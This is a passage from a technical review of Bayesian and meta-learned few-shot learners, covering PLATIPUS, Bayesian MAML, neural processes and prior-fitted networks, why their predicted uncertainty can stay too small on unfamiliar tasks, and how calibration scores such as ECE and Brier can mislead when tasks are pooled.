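The noise variance in step 2 is the same for every task. Finn and colleagues name this as a weakness, calling PLATIPUS a "relatively impoverished estimator of posterior variance" that may work less well when some tasks are much more ambiguous than others.

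The one-weight example shows why. With a step size of 0.2, adapting to the context point turns a starting weight θ₀ into 0.2θ₀ + 0.8, which multiplies the variance of the starting weights by 0.04. The starting weights therefore need a variance of 5 for the adapted models to have the correct variance of 0.2. If another task's context point has φ = 0, it carries no information about θ. The gradient is zero, so the models don't change, and their variance stays at 5 when it should be 1. A starting variance of 1 would be right for this task, but it would give the first task's adapted models a variance of 0.04, one-fifth of the correct value. Finn and colleagues suggest letting the noise depend on the context set.

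#### Bayesian MAML

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, keep a fixed set of models instead of drawing new ones for each task. Each model, which they call a particle, is a full set of weights. The particles adapt to the context set together, by a rule called Stein variational gradient descent:

θ ← θ + ε × average over j of [κ(θⱼ, θ)∇log p(θⱼ) + ∇κ(θⱼ, θ)]

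Here p is the posterior up to a constant, ε is the step size, and κ measures how similar two particles are. The first part of the sum moves each particle towards weights that fit the data, mostly following the gradients of nearby particles. The second part pushes particles apart so that they don't all end up at the same solution. With a single particle, the second part has no effect and the rule becomes ordinary gradient descent, as in MAML.

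Meta-training learns the starting positions of all the particles. Kim and colleagues saw a danger in judging them only by their accuracy on the queries, because a large network can overfit to these examples and lose its spread. They therefore use a different target:

1. Adapt the particles to the context set for a few steps.
2. Copy them and continue adapting the copies, now with the query labels included.
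3. Adjust the starting positions so that the particles from step 1 land closer to the copies.

The copied particles approximate a posterior based on more data, so they still have some spread. Kim and colleagues call the training objective the chaser loss because the original particles chase the copies. In their experiments, one adaptation step for each set was enough.

Bayesian MAML predicts by averaging the distributions that its particles output. Five particles require about five times the memory and computation of one, although Kim and colleagues reduced this for image classification by having the particles share all layers except the last. More particles did not always help, as ten were slightly less accurate than five on images, which Kim and colleagues suggest may be due to instability in the update rule.

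A small number of models also gives only a rough estimate of the variance. With ten independent draws from a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 24%, and reducing the error to 7% takes about a hundred draws. PLATIPUS has this sampling error on top of any error in its learned distribution. But sampling has the advantage of providing the candidate functions needed to separate noise from knowledge uncertainty.

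### Networks that output the distribution

The remaining methods don't calculate a posterior over weights or adapt any weights to the new task. Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, introduced a simple version, which makes a prediction in three steps:

1. An encoder network converts each context pair (x, y) into a list of numbers, 128 of them in the curve-fitting experiments.
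2. The model averages these lists into a single summary.
3. A decoder network takes the summary and a query position, and outputs a mean and a variance, or class probabilities if the task is classification.

In training, the program picks a random function, reveals a random number of its points and adjusts both networks to lower the NLL of the function's values. The networks learn to output a wide distribution where the revealed points don't determine the value, because a narrow one would often miss it and receive a heavy penalty. When the task was to complete images of handwritten digits and the only known pixel was a black one at the edge, the prediction was roughly the average of all digits.

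The amount of computation grows with the number of context points plus the number of queries. Averaging also makes the order of the context points irrelevant. But it discards the number of points, so five identical context pairs produce the same summary, and therefore the same variance, as one pair. In the one-weight example, five identical measurements should reduce the variance of θ from 0.2 to 0.05.

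A conditional neural process also predicts each query separately. Its predictions can show that two neighbouring values are both uncertain, but not that they are likely to be high or low together, so the model can't generate a plausible complete curve.

#### Sampling whole functions and using attention

*Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) solves this with a random variable z that represents the whole function. The summary of the context set determines the mean and variance of z. The model draws a value of z and uses it for all queries, which yields one complete curve. A second draw yields another curve, and the differences between the curves represent knowledge uncertainty.

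This requires sampling again. The exact likelihood of the labels is usually too hard to calculate, so training maximises a lower bound on it instead. As in PLATIPUS, the bound includes a penalty for the gap between the distribution of z based on the context set and the one based on all the points.

Many variants followed, often with confusingly similar names. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) sorts them into classes, separating conditional models, which output the distribution directly, from models with a latent variable such as z.

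*Transformer Neural Processes* (Nguyen and Grover, 2022) replaces the averaged summary with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each query, the transformer uses attention to weight each context point by its relevance to the query. Nguyen and Grover train it to predict the labels as a sequence, so the probability of several labels together is the product of each label's probability given the earlier ones. Versions that capture more of the relationships between queries need more computation.

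#### Prior-fitted networks

The methods above meta-train on whatever tasks are available. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, instead write a program that generates artificial tasks, and this program defines the prior. They train a transformer, called a prior-fitted network (PFN), by repeating these steps:

1. Generate a random task and a dataset from it.
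2. Hide some of the labels.
3. Give the transformer the remaining examples as context, along with the inputs whose labels are hidden.
4. Adjust its weights to lower the NLL of the hidden labels.

The trained network outputs its predictions for a new dataset in one pass, with no further training. The designer only needs a way to simulate data from the prior, whereas most Bayesian inference methods also need a formula for the probability of each function.

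For numerical answers, Müller and colleagues divide the range into intervals and have the PFN assign a probability to each, as though the intervals were classes. They set the boundaries so that each interval is equally likely under the prior. The resulting distribution looks like a bar chart and, unlike a bell curve, can have two peaks, at 2 and 6 for example.

TabPFN applies this approach to tables of data, where each row is an example and each column is a feature. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version trained on artificial tables generated by a mixture of random causal models and random neural networks. Later versions added common defects to the tables, such as missing values, outliers and useless columns. TabICL is a related family of models. *TabICLv2* (2026) presents an open version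 that also learns a new table in a single pass.

Attention is slow on large tables. With N context rows and M query rows, the amount of computation grows with N(N + M), though recent versions of TabPFN can store the results for the context rows and reuse them for later queries. Johnson and colleagues timed TabPFN 2.5 against an ordinary Gaussian process. With 100 rows and 10 input columns, the Gaussian process took 1.2 seconds on a standard processor, while TabPFN took 1.4 seconds on a graphics card or 21 on the standard processor. With 1,600 rows and 40 columns, the Gaussian process took 467 seconds, while TabPFN took 4.8 on the graphics card or 119 on the standard processor. So TabPFN saves time on larger problems, but for a typical few-shot task the Gaussian process is just as fast and needs no graphics card.

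#### Why the training objective gives the right distribution

Neural processes that output the distribution directly and PFNs share one training objective, the average NLL of hidden labels:

loss = average over tasks of −log q(y | x, D)

Here D is the context set, x the query, y its true label and q the network's output. Müller and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest possible loss outputs the exact posterior predictive distribution of the training tasks, even though the formula contains no posterior.

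Suppose that the same context set and query occur in many training tasks, and that the hidden label is 2 in 70% of them and 6 in the other 30%. The network receives the same inputs each time, so it must give the same answer. If it assigns 70% to the label 2 and 30% to the label 6, its average loss is 0.61. If it assigns 99% and 1%, the loss is 1.39. No other answer does better than 70%, because the loss, NLL, is a proper score. By definition, 70% is also the posterior predictive probability, which is the share of tasks with label 2 among all training tasks that could have produced this context set.

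In general, the average loss for a given context set and query is

H(p) + KL(p, q)

where p is the posterior predictive distribution. The first term is the entropy of p, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only if the two are equal. Training can't change the first term, so lowering the loss means bringing q closer to p.

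A PFN trained on simulated tasks from the one-weight example would therefore learn to output a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 2.05 for the query at φ = 3, without calculating θ.

The proof requires a network that can represent the correct distribution. A conditional neural process that outputs a normal distribution can't represent two peaks. At best, it can match the mean and variance of p, as in the earlier example with peaks at 2 and 6.

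Training must also get close to the lowest loss. Müller and colleagues tested this with Gaussian processes, where the exact answer is known, and the PFN's intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the smoothness of the functions was also unknown, there was no exact formula to compare against, but the PFN achieved a better NLL than two standard approximations and was at least 200 times faster.

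In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more realistic tables. They kept the input columns from TabICL's artificial data but generated the labels with small random neural networks, so that a slow sampling method could approximate the correct posterior. The PFN came close to this approximation, and the gap was largest for context sizes that had been rare in training.

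Hülskamp and colleagues also found that PFNs trained separately in the same way gave somewhat different predictions, and that larger models did not eliminate the disagreement. Averaging the outputs of several PFNs consistently improved the predictions. A single PFN's predictive distribution doesn't include this uncertainty about the outcome of its training.

The proof covers only tasks from the training distribution. Hülskamp and colleagues show that if new tasks follow another distribution, the best predictor is the posterior predictive distribution for those tasks, which the network was never trained to produce. If the prior can't generate a task, training doesn't directly constrain the network's answer.

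#### Scoring a task with these networks

These networks have no formula for the joint probability of a context set, but they can calculate it one label at a time. The network predicts the first label from no context, then the second label from the first, and so on. The score for the task is the sum of the NLLs. For the conflicting labels 1 and −1 in the one-weight example, an ideal network would have an NLL of 1.43 on the first label and 4.12 on the second. The total of 5.55 equals the joint NLL from LUMA's formula.

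A real network will match the formula only approximately, and its total may depend on the order of the labels. Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues warn that a conditional neural process's predictions for different context sets need not be consistent with any single prior. The network must also have trained on very small context sets, because its first predictions use almost no data.

The table compares the methods on a new task.

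| Method | Source of the variance | Needs several models or samples? | Can it score a whole task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPaCA and LUMA | Posterior over weights, plus a fixed noise variance | No | Yes, with an exact formula under the learned prior |
| PLATIPUS and Bayesian MAML | Disagreement between adapted models, plus noise | Yes | Only roughly, by averaging the labels' probability over models before adaptation |
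| Latent neural processes | Differences between sampled curves, plus noise | Yes | Only roughly, by sampling or with a lower bound |
| Conditional and transformer neural processes, PFNs | Direct output of the trained network | No | Yes, one label at a time, but the result is approximate and may depend on their order |

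## Why the uncertainty can stay too small

A few-shot learner can compute its uncertainty exactly as designed and still be overconfident on an unfamiliar task, for at least four reasons. Its predicted uncertainty may shrink the further it extrapolates. The variance formula may not depend on the labels in the context set. The meta-training tasks may not resemble the real ones. And a learner that predicts each query separately may treat errors as independent when they have a common source.

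### Certainty that grows with distance

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a classifier made of such units approaches complete certainty as its input grows in almost any direction.

A ReLU network can be almost certain of its prediction on a very large input because the network is piecewise linear. For any given input, some units are on and the rest output zero. As long as this pattern stays the same, the network multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so each class score is a linear function of the input. There are finitely many patterns, and each covers a region with flat sides, so an input that keeps growing in one direction eventually enters a region that extends to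 infinity and stays there. In that region, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows in proportion to the input. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then pushes the highest probability towards 1. The proof by Hein and colleagues requires that no two classes have identical weights in these regions, and they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.

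Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the gap between their scores at distance t in the outermost region is 0.4t − 1. Its confidence is 73% at distance 5, 95% at distance 10 and 99.9% at distance 20, even if no training example lay beyond distance 5. A common correction for overconfidence divides all scores by a constant. With a constant of 2, the confidence at distance 20 falls to 97%, but at distance 40 it is above 99.9% again.

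Hoffmann and Klein extend the theorem to few-shot learners. In their medical application, only the date of the prediction moves far from the training data, while the numbers that describe the brain scan stay in their usual range. These fixed inputs add a constant to each unit in the first layer, which leaves an ordinary ReLU network with time as its only input, so the theorem still applies.

The second step adds the context set. In their learner, one network turns each past scan and its diagnosis into a matrix of weights. The average of these matrices is the last layer of a second network, which makes the prediction. Once the patient's history is given, all the weights of the second network are fixed, so the theorem applies again. Whatever the history, the learner becomes almost certain about predictions far enough ahead, though the history affects how far ahead that is. The same reasoning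 covers conditional neural processes, because their summary of the context set acts as a constant in the decoder's first layer.

These theorems concern class probabilities, but the same piecewise argument applies to numerical answers. If a neural process has a ReLU decoder, the raw output that sets its variance is also linear far from the data. The predicted variance therefore usually either keeps growing or shrinks to its minimum, and training on nearby data does little to determine which.

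#### Uncertain weights in the last layer

To remedy this, Hoffmann and Klein treat the last layer's weights as uncertain. They use a Laplace approximation, a bell curve centred on the estimated weights, whose width depends on how steeply the posterior falls off around them. The learner draws many sets of class scores from the resulting distribution, converts each set into probabilities and averages the probabilities.

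This helps because the spread of the scores also grows with distance. In the example, suppose the gap between the scores has a mean of 0.4t − 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4t. At distance 20 the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 8, so a fair number of draws favour the other class, and the average probability is about 80% instead of 99.9%. Because the mean and the standard deviation grow at the same rate, the probability levels off at 84% further out.

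A confidence of 84% is still much too high if the learner is only guessing. In Hoffmann and Klein's simulations, even the Bayesian version remained overconfident far from the context points. They also used a small sample of data from the distant period to help choose the prior variance, which affects the spread. Someone who gives a learner an unfamiliar task may have no such sample.

#### Changing the network or its training

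Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function (RBF) networks avoid the problem. Each unit in an RBF network responds to the input's distance from one training example, and its response approaches zero as that distance grows. The class scores then approach zero too, so each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues call a similar guarantee for other neural networks an important open problem.

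Their practical solution keeps the ReLU units and changes the training. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss penalizes confident answers to them. A network trained only on the noise images themselves remained confident on slightly altered versions of them. A stronger method searches around each noise image for the variation that produces the most confident answer, and trains on that. This lowered the network's confidence on noise and on pictures from unrelated datasets, while its error on the original task stayed about the same.

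This is encouraging, but the tests used ordinary image classifiers with plenty of training data. For a few-shot learner, the designer would have to invent unfamiliar tasks rather than unfamiliar images, and the equivalent of noise is less obvious. Pixel values also have a fixed range, so an image can't be infinitely far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images.

### A variance that ignores the labels

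A prediction can be too narrow even close to the training inputs if the learner's uncertainty doesn't depend on how badly the context labels fit. In the one-weight example, changing the context label from 1 to 10 raised the label's NLL under the prior from 1.43 to 41.03 but left the posterior variance of θ at 0.2.

The logarithm of the posterior shows why. Apart from a constant, it is

−½(1 + φ²/0.25)θ² + (φy/0.25)θ

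The label y appears only in the second term, which moves the peak of the curve. The width depends on the first term, which contains only the input feature φ and the fixed variances. With φ = 1 the precision is 5 for every possible label.

The formula that Park and colleagues use for LUMA's posterior covariance contains the positions of the context points but not their labels, as in any Gaussian regression with a fixed prior and fixed noise. Five points from a parabola therefore give the same variances as five points from a sine wave at the same positions. The labels can affect LUMA's variance only when the method uses them to choose between several learned priors.

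The formula is correct if the prior is correct. Under that prior, a label at least 10 away from zero has a probability of less than one in a billion billion. A person who saw such a label would conclude that the model was wrong, but the learner's calculation includes no alternative model, so it treats the label as a rare accident.

The standard Bayesian remedy is to treat the noise variance as unknown too. Suppose the learner gives it an inverse-gamma prior, a common choice for variances, with shape 3 and mean 0.25, and keeps the prior variance of θ at four times the noise variance, as in the original example. Labels that fit badly now raise the estimated noise variance, and every other variance rises with it. At φ = 3, the predictive variance is 2.0 after a label of 1 and 34 after a label of 10.

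This remedy multiplies the variance by the same factor at every query and keeps the assumption that y is proportional to φ, so the learner still predicts 24 at φ = 3 after a label of 10. If the task involves another kind of function, the wider interval may be centred in the wrong place.

LUMA's separate score for the context set does register the surprise, but a program that reads only the variance will miss it.

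Neural processes and PFNs take the labels as input, so their predictive variance can depend on the labels. But they learn the posterior predictive distribution of their training tasks. If those tasks all have the same noise variance and the same Gaussian prior, the ideal variance again does not depend on the labels. Such training would almost never include a label of 10, so the networks' actual output after one could be almost anything.

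### Tasks that the training program cannot generate

Hülskamp and colleagues analyse this problem for PFNs. They compare a PFN's average NLL on real tasks with that of an ideal predictor that knows the true distribution of every task. The difference has three sources:

- Context error comes from having only a limited number of context examples. Exact Bayesian inference has this error too.
- Amortization error is the gap between the network and the exact posterior predictive distribution of its training tasks.
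- Prior error comes from the difference between the training tasks and the real ones.

Prior error itself has three parts, and the full formula is

excess NLL = coverage + λ(amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

Here λ is the share of real cases the training program could have generated. The coverage term measures how far the real tasks are from the closest tasks the program can generate. The transport term is positive if the network does badly on an unusually large share of the real cases. The off-support term applies to the remaining cases, and compares the network's predictions with those of the closest task in the prior. It can be negative, because a network sometimes generalizes beyond its prior.

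Suppose a PFN trains on one-weight tasks with a noise variance of 0.25, but the real tasks have a noise variance of 4. With enough context points, an exact Bayesian learner would estimate θ almost perfectly, but the coverage error would still be 6.1 for every prediction. If the PFN kept using the noise level from training, its 90% intervals would contain only about 32% of the outcomes, and adding more context points would not help.

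The training objective targets only the amortization error. The loss is an average over generated tasks, so a task that the program never generates contributes nothing to it. Two networks could both reach the lowest possible loss and still make completely different predictions on such a task. The exact Bayesian prediction may also be undefined, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by a probability of zero. The network's prediction then depends on its architecture and on chance events during training.

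Hülskamp and colleagues found signs of this in eight copies of TabICLv2, which they trained with different starting weights and synthetic data. They compared 30 real datasets that fit the training prior with 38 that did not. The 38 included datasets with more than 100 columns or 48,000 training rows, and datasets with test data from a later period or from different groups. The median divergence between the copies' predictions was about four times as high on the unfamiliar datasets (0.0043 against 0.0011). In the median unfamiliar dataset, two copies chose different classes in 2.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for the familiar datasets, though this difference could be due to chance. The two collections also differ in size and subject, so the comparison is only a rough test of the theory.

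Averaging the copies' predictions gives some protection. If one network assigns the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.1, their NLLs average 1.20, while the averaged prediction of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.69. The averaged prediction's NLL is never worse than the networks' average NLL, even on unfamiliar tasks. But averaging does not remove an error that all the networks share. On 170 real classification datasets, averaging improved the average log score by only 0.8%.

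These errors do not always make a learner overconfident. If the real tasks were less noisy than the training tasks, the PFN's predictions would be too wide. Hülskamp and colleagues also found that PFNs were well calibrated on average on familiar tasks, despite amortization error.

### The limits of exact Bayesian inference

Exact inference would remove the amortization error, but it may not make a network uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Many researchers assume that it would, which D'Angelo and Henning (2021) dispute with a simple example in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Suppose a model contains only two functions, g and h, that differ at every input, and the data come from g. The model can soon identify g from data in a small range of inputs. It then has no knowledge uncertainty left at any input, however far from the data.

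The confidence in that example is justified because g is the right function. The posterior can be just as concentrated on one function when both are wrong. Suppose g predicts 0 and h predicts 2 at five context points, the noise variance is 0.25, and all five labels are 1.2. Neither function fits well, but the labels are about 3,000 times more likely under h than under g. If the two functions started with equal probability, the posterior probability of h is 99.97%.

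D'Angelo and Henning also examine neural networks, because these can represent far more than two functions. A Bayesian neural network with infinitely wide layers is equivalent to a Gaussian process, which allows exact inference. The type of unit determines the kernel, the function that gives the covariance between the network's outputs at two inputs. With the widely used squared-exponential kernel, this covariance depends only on the distance between the inputs. Knowledge uncertainty then starts at the same level everywhere and falls only near the data, which is what a user would want.

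ReLU units lead to a different kernel, in which the initial uncertainty varies from input to input and covariance does not follow distance. In a test with two clusters of data points, the remaining uncertainty did not reliably indicate where the data lay. D'Angelo and Henning found similar behavior in networks of ordinary width, using a slow but accurate sampling method. With handwritten digits as the familiar images, they also found a digit that received much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing. They picked these two images as extremes, so the result shows that the uncertainty ranges for digits and clothing overlap, but not how often a digit receives the higher uncertainty.

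Their most relevant argument for few-shot learning is that assumptions that improve generalization can also keep uncertainty low on unfamiliar inputs. They fitted periodic data with a squared-exponential kernel and with a kernel that assumes periodic functions. The periodic kernel halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty stayed low far from the data. Meta-training has a similar effect. A prior over sine waves lets a learner predict a whole curve from five points, but it also keeps the learner's uncertainty small if the curve is not a sine wave.

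The best reply is that the problem comes from the prior rather than from Bayesian inference, and that designers can choose a better prior. D'Angelo and Henning's own results provide some evidence for this. Networks with cosine units, whose kernel is close to the squared-exponential kernel, became more uncertain away from the data, as they should. Confidence far from the data is also sometimes right, as when MAML traced a sine wave through a half of the input range that had no context points.

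In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained image classifiers on 5,000 examples or fewer and found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding non-Bayesian scores. This shows that Bayesian methods can help when data are scarce, but it doesn't show that their uncertainty is high enough to rely on.

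Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge that their experiments in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, an earlier version of the critique, cover only low-dimensional problems. High-dimensional inputs are also difficult for the reply. D'Angelo and Henning expect the link between the squared-exponential kernel's uncertainty and the density of the data to weaken greatly as the number of dimensions rises, so a prior that widens properly around a curve may not do so for images.

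D'Angelo and Henning suggest checking a model by generating inputs for which its uncertainty is low. If these inputs do not resemble the training data, the model is confident where it should not be. This check does not require guessing which unfamiliar inputs users will encounter.

### Priors learned from too few tasks

A few-shot learner usually learns its prior from meta-training tasks, and too few tasks can make that prior too narrow. Suppose a task parameter θ has a true variance of 1 across tasks, and the learner estimates its mean and variance from three tasks in which it can measure θ exactly. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is 0.67 on average. The squared distance between a new task's θ and the estimated mean is 1.33 on average, because the estimated mean also has error. The learned variance is therefore about half of what it should be. With 20 tasks, the two figures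 are 0.95 and 1.05, and the problem almost disappears.

A neural network has many more parameters than a mean and a variance, so it can adapt its prior even more closely to a few tasks. F-PACOH, the method that Rothfuss and colleagues used to tune the wafer-inspection robot, adds a penalty to discourage this. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned prior's distribution over function values at randomly chosen inputs and that of a default Gaussian process with wide predictions. The fit to the meta-training data outweighs the penalty where those data are plentiful, but where there are none, only the penalty acts, and it pulls the prior back towards the default.

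The penalty helps less when the inputs are familiar but the function is not. If meta-training covers the whole input range with sine waves, the data outweigh the penalty everywhere, and the learned prior can still be narrow when the new task is a parabola. F-PACOH also learns a Gaussian process, so after meta-training its variance does not depend on the context labels, as described above. The designer must also choose the default process, and one that is too narrow would give little protection.

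### Predicting each query separately

A conditional neural process can also be overconfident about several answers taken together. In the one-weight example, suppose the learner has seen its context point and must predict the average of ten new measurements at φ = 1. Each measurement has a predictive variance of 0.45, of which 0.2 comes from not knowing θ and 0.25 from noise. If the ten errors were independent, the average would have a variance of 0.045. But all ten measurements depend on the same θ, so only the noise averages out. The correct variance is 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225, five times as large.

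Predicting each point separately also makes the learner's updates inconsistent. A valid probability model gives the same prediction for a query whether a new labelled point is added to the context set or the joint prediction for that point and the query is conditioned on the label. In a conditional neural process, adding the point to the context set changes the prediction, but conditioning on its label does not, because the joint prediction treats the two labels as independent.

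Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, measures this conflict by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the added point. The result depends on the number of context points, because the network averages their encodings into one summary. If r is the average of n encodings, a new point with encoding h moves it by (h − r)/(n + 1). For a decoder that is linear in the summary and has a constant variance σ², the gap is

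[w · (h − r)]² / (2σ²(n + 1)²)

where w contains the decoder's weights at the query.

The gap therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the number of context points. If the weights and encodings have a length of at most 1 and σ = 1, the largest possible gap is 0.5 with one context point, 0.056 with five and 0.0002 with 100. The gap is largest when the new point's encoding is the opposite of all the earlier ones. Young proves that the gap shrinks at the same rate for many nonlinear decoders, but only once the context set is large enough, so the proof may not cover a few-shot learner.

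The gap equals the size of the learner's update and does not measure overconfidence. Young points out that a gap of zero would mean the learner ignored the new evidence. A Gaussian process also changes its predictions when a point arrives, but the change agrees with its own joint distribution. Young's results show that a conditional neural process's updates can depart most from the rules of probability when the context set is small and the new point is surprising, and an unfamiliar few-shot task is likely to meet both conditions. The results do not show that the process has too little variance after an update.

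Where consistency matters, Young recommends larger context sets or a model that is consistent by design. Few-shot learners cannot use larger context sets. ALPaCA is consistent by design because it uses exact Gaussian formulas, but its variance does not depend on the labels. Transformer neural processes that predict one label at a time can represent the shared error in the ten measurements, although their joint prediction may change with the order of the queries.

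## Scoring calibration across tasks

Researchers test whether a learner's uncertainty is too small by comparing its predicted probabilities with the outcomes of many queries. They use several scores for this, and each fails to detect some problems.

### Scores for class probabilities

The most common calibration score is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into bins according to the learner's confidence in its top choice, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

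ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose a learner makes 100 predictions. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 80 of them and gets 60 right, which is 75%. It assigns 0.6 to the other 20 and gets 12 right, which is 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

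A learner can have an ECE of 0 and still be useless, for example if it assigns 20% to each of five classes for every picture. Overconfidence and underconfidence also cancel if they fall in the same bin. Since the ECE covers only the top choice, it does not measure whether a learner gives too little probability to a dangerous but less likely diagnosis.

The ECE is too high on average in small samples. A perfectly calibrated learner that assigns a confidence of 0.8 to each of ten queries will often get seven or nine right instead of eight, so its ECE averages about 0.10. With 100 queries, the average is 0.03.

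The MCE is even more sensitive to small samples, because a bin containing a single wrong prediction made with confidence 0.7 produces an MCE of at least 0.7. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for tabular models, reports an ECE of about 0.03 for TabPFN 2.0 on one collection of benchmark tables, but an MCE of about 0.25. Without the bin sizes, a reader can't tell whether the high MCE reflects a real weakness or a nearly empty bin.

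The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome:

Brier = average over predictions of Σ (p_k − y_k)²

The sum runs over the classes k, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If the learner with the ECE of 0.12 is choosing between two classes, its Brier score is 0.432. If its confidence in the first 80 predictions had been 0.75 instead of 0.9, its ECE would have been 0 and its Brier score 0.396. Miscalibration therefore accounts for only 0.036 of the score, and the rest arises because the learner's confidence doesn't fully separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

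Like the NLL, the Brier score is proper and rewards informative predictions, but the score alone doesn't show how much of it is due to miscalibration. It also barely distinguishes degrees of extreme overconfidence. If a learner raises its confidence in a wrong answer from 0.99 to 0.9999, its Brier score on that query rises only from 1.96 to 2.00, while its NLL doubles from 4.6 to 9.2.

### Scores for numerical predictions

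For numerical answers, the simplest check is coverage:

coverage = (number of true values inside their intervals) / N

Coverage doesn't measure how wide the intervals are. A learner could achieve exactly the right coverage for its 90% intervals by returning an infinitely wide interval for nine queries in ten and an empty one for the tenth. A true value just outside the interval also counts the same as one far outside it, and coverage tests only one probability level.

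*Meta-Learning to Calibrate Gaussian Processes with Deep Kernels for Regression Uncertainty Estimation* (Iwata and Kumagai, 2023) uses a version of the ECE that tests nine probability levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. For each level p, the learner's predictive distribution gives a value that the answer should fall below with probability p. The score is the average gap between p and the share of answers that fall below that value.

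If the answers follow a bell curve, this ECE is about 0.10 when the learner's standard deviation is half the correct one and about 0.11 when it is twice the correct one. A tester can therefore see from the score that the width is wrong, but not whether it is too narrow or too wide. The direction matters for safety, and the tester can find it by also checking coverage.

### Why pooling tasks is misleading

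Suppose a learner answers equal numbers of queries from a familiar and an unfamiliar task, always with a confidence of 0.8. It gets 100% right on the familiar task and 60% right on the unfamiliar one. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the pooled ECE is 0. Each task has an ECE of 0.2 when scored separately, but pooling lets the learner's underconfidence on the familiar task cancel its overconfidence on the unfamiliar one.

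Proper scores are less misleading. With two classes, this learner has a pooled Brier score of 0.32, while one with correct confidences of 1.0 on the familiar task and 0.6 on the unfamiliar one would score 0.24. Comparing the two learners would reveal the difference, but a score of 0.32 alone would not indicate a problem.

Testers should report calibration separately by task, by number of context examples, and by how much the task differs from the meta-training tasks. They should also say whether confidence was higher or lower than accuracy.

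Scoring each task separately makes the small-sample bias worse, since a few-shot benchmark may have only a few dozen queries per task. One solution is to pool only tasks of the same kind, such as all parabolas with five context points. Another is to simulate the score a perfectly calibrated learner would get with the same number of queries, and use that as the baseline instead of 0.

Researchers have started to distinguish mild distribution shifts from severe ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests TabPFN and TabICL on 14 shifted datasets and sorts the shifts by how much accuracy the models lose, from negligible to catastrophic. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) recommends benchmarks that include data from later periods, data from other institutions, and loan portfolios chosen at varying distances from the model's training data.

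### Early measurements on few-shot learners

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2019) made one of the early comparisons of calibration in *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference*. Their method, VAMPIRE, is a version of MAML that learns a normal distribution for each network weight and adapts both its mean and its variance to the new task, whereas PLATIPUS adapts only the mean.

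Five learners were tested on mini-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Each task had five classes with one labelled image per class. The test set has 20 classes, and all 15,504 possible combinations of five were used.

| Method | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.041 | 0.124 |
| PLATIPUS | 0.032 | 0.108 |
| Amortised meta-learner | 0.026 | 0.058 |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| VAMPIRE | 0.008 | 0.038 |

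The Bayesian methods all had lower calibration errors than MAML, but these figures almost certainly come from pooled tasks. Each task has 75 query images, 15 per class, and the learners are right about half the time. Even with perfect calibration, the ECE of a single task of that size would average about 0.05, so an ECE of 0.008 is possible only if the tasks are combined before it is calculated. The figures show good calibration on average over tasks from one image collection, but errors on individual tasks could cancel out in that average.

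The same paper includes a curve-fitting test on a mixture of sine waves and straight lines. VAMPIRE was better calibrated than Bayesian MAML, but its squared error was twice as large (2.24 against 1.12). In this test, Nguyen and colleagues found PLATIPUS about as well calibrated as VAMPIRE.

A year later, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2020) repeated the sine-and-line test in *PAC-Bayes Meta-learning with Implicit Task-specific Posteriors* and got a different ranking. They used a smaller network and added a new method, SImPa, which can represent more complicated distributions of weights than separate bell curves. SImPa had the lowest calibration error. PLATIPUS now did slightly worse than Bayesian MAML and was not much better than ordinary MAML, which suggests PLATIPUS's predictive variance was very small. In both papers, the researchers retrained the competing methods themselves and ran Bayesian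 MAML without its chaser loss in the curve-fitting tests, so the ranking of the older methods seems to depend heavily on how they are trained.

#### Training for calibration

Iwata and Kumagai made calibration part of the training objective. Their learner starts with a Gaussian process on learned features, similar to the methods that apply Bayesian formulas to a network's outputs, and then corrects its probabilities. For example, if most context labels fall in the lower half of their predictive distributions, the correction moves probability towards lower values. Because a correction based on a handful of labels could easily be wrong, the learner mixes the corrected and original distributions in proportions learned from earlier tasks. Meta-training minimises a weighted sum of the squared error and the calibration error on the queries.

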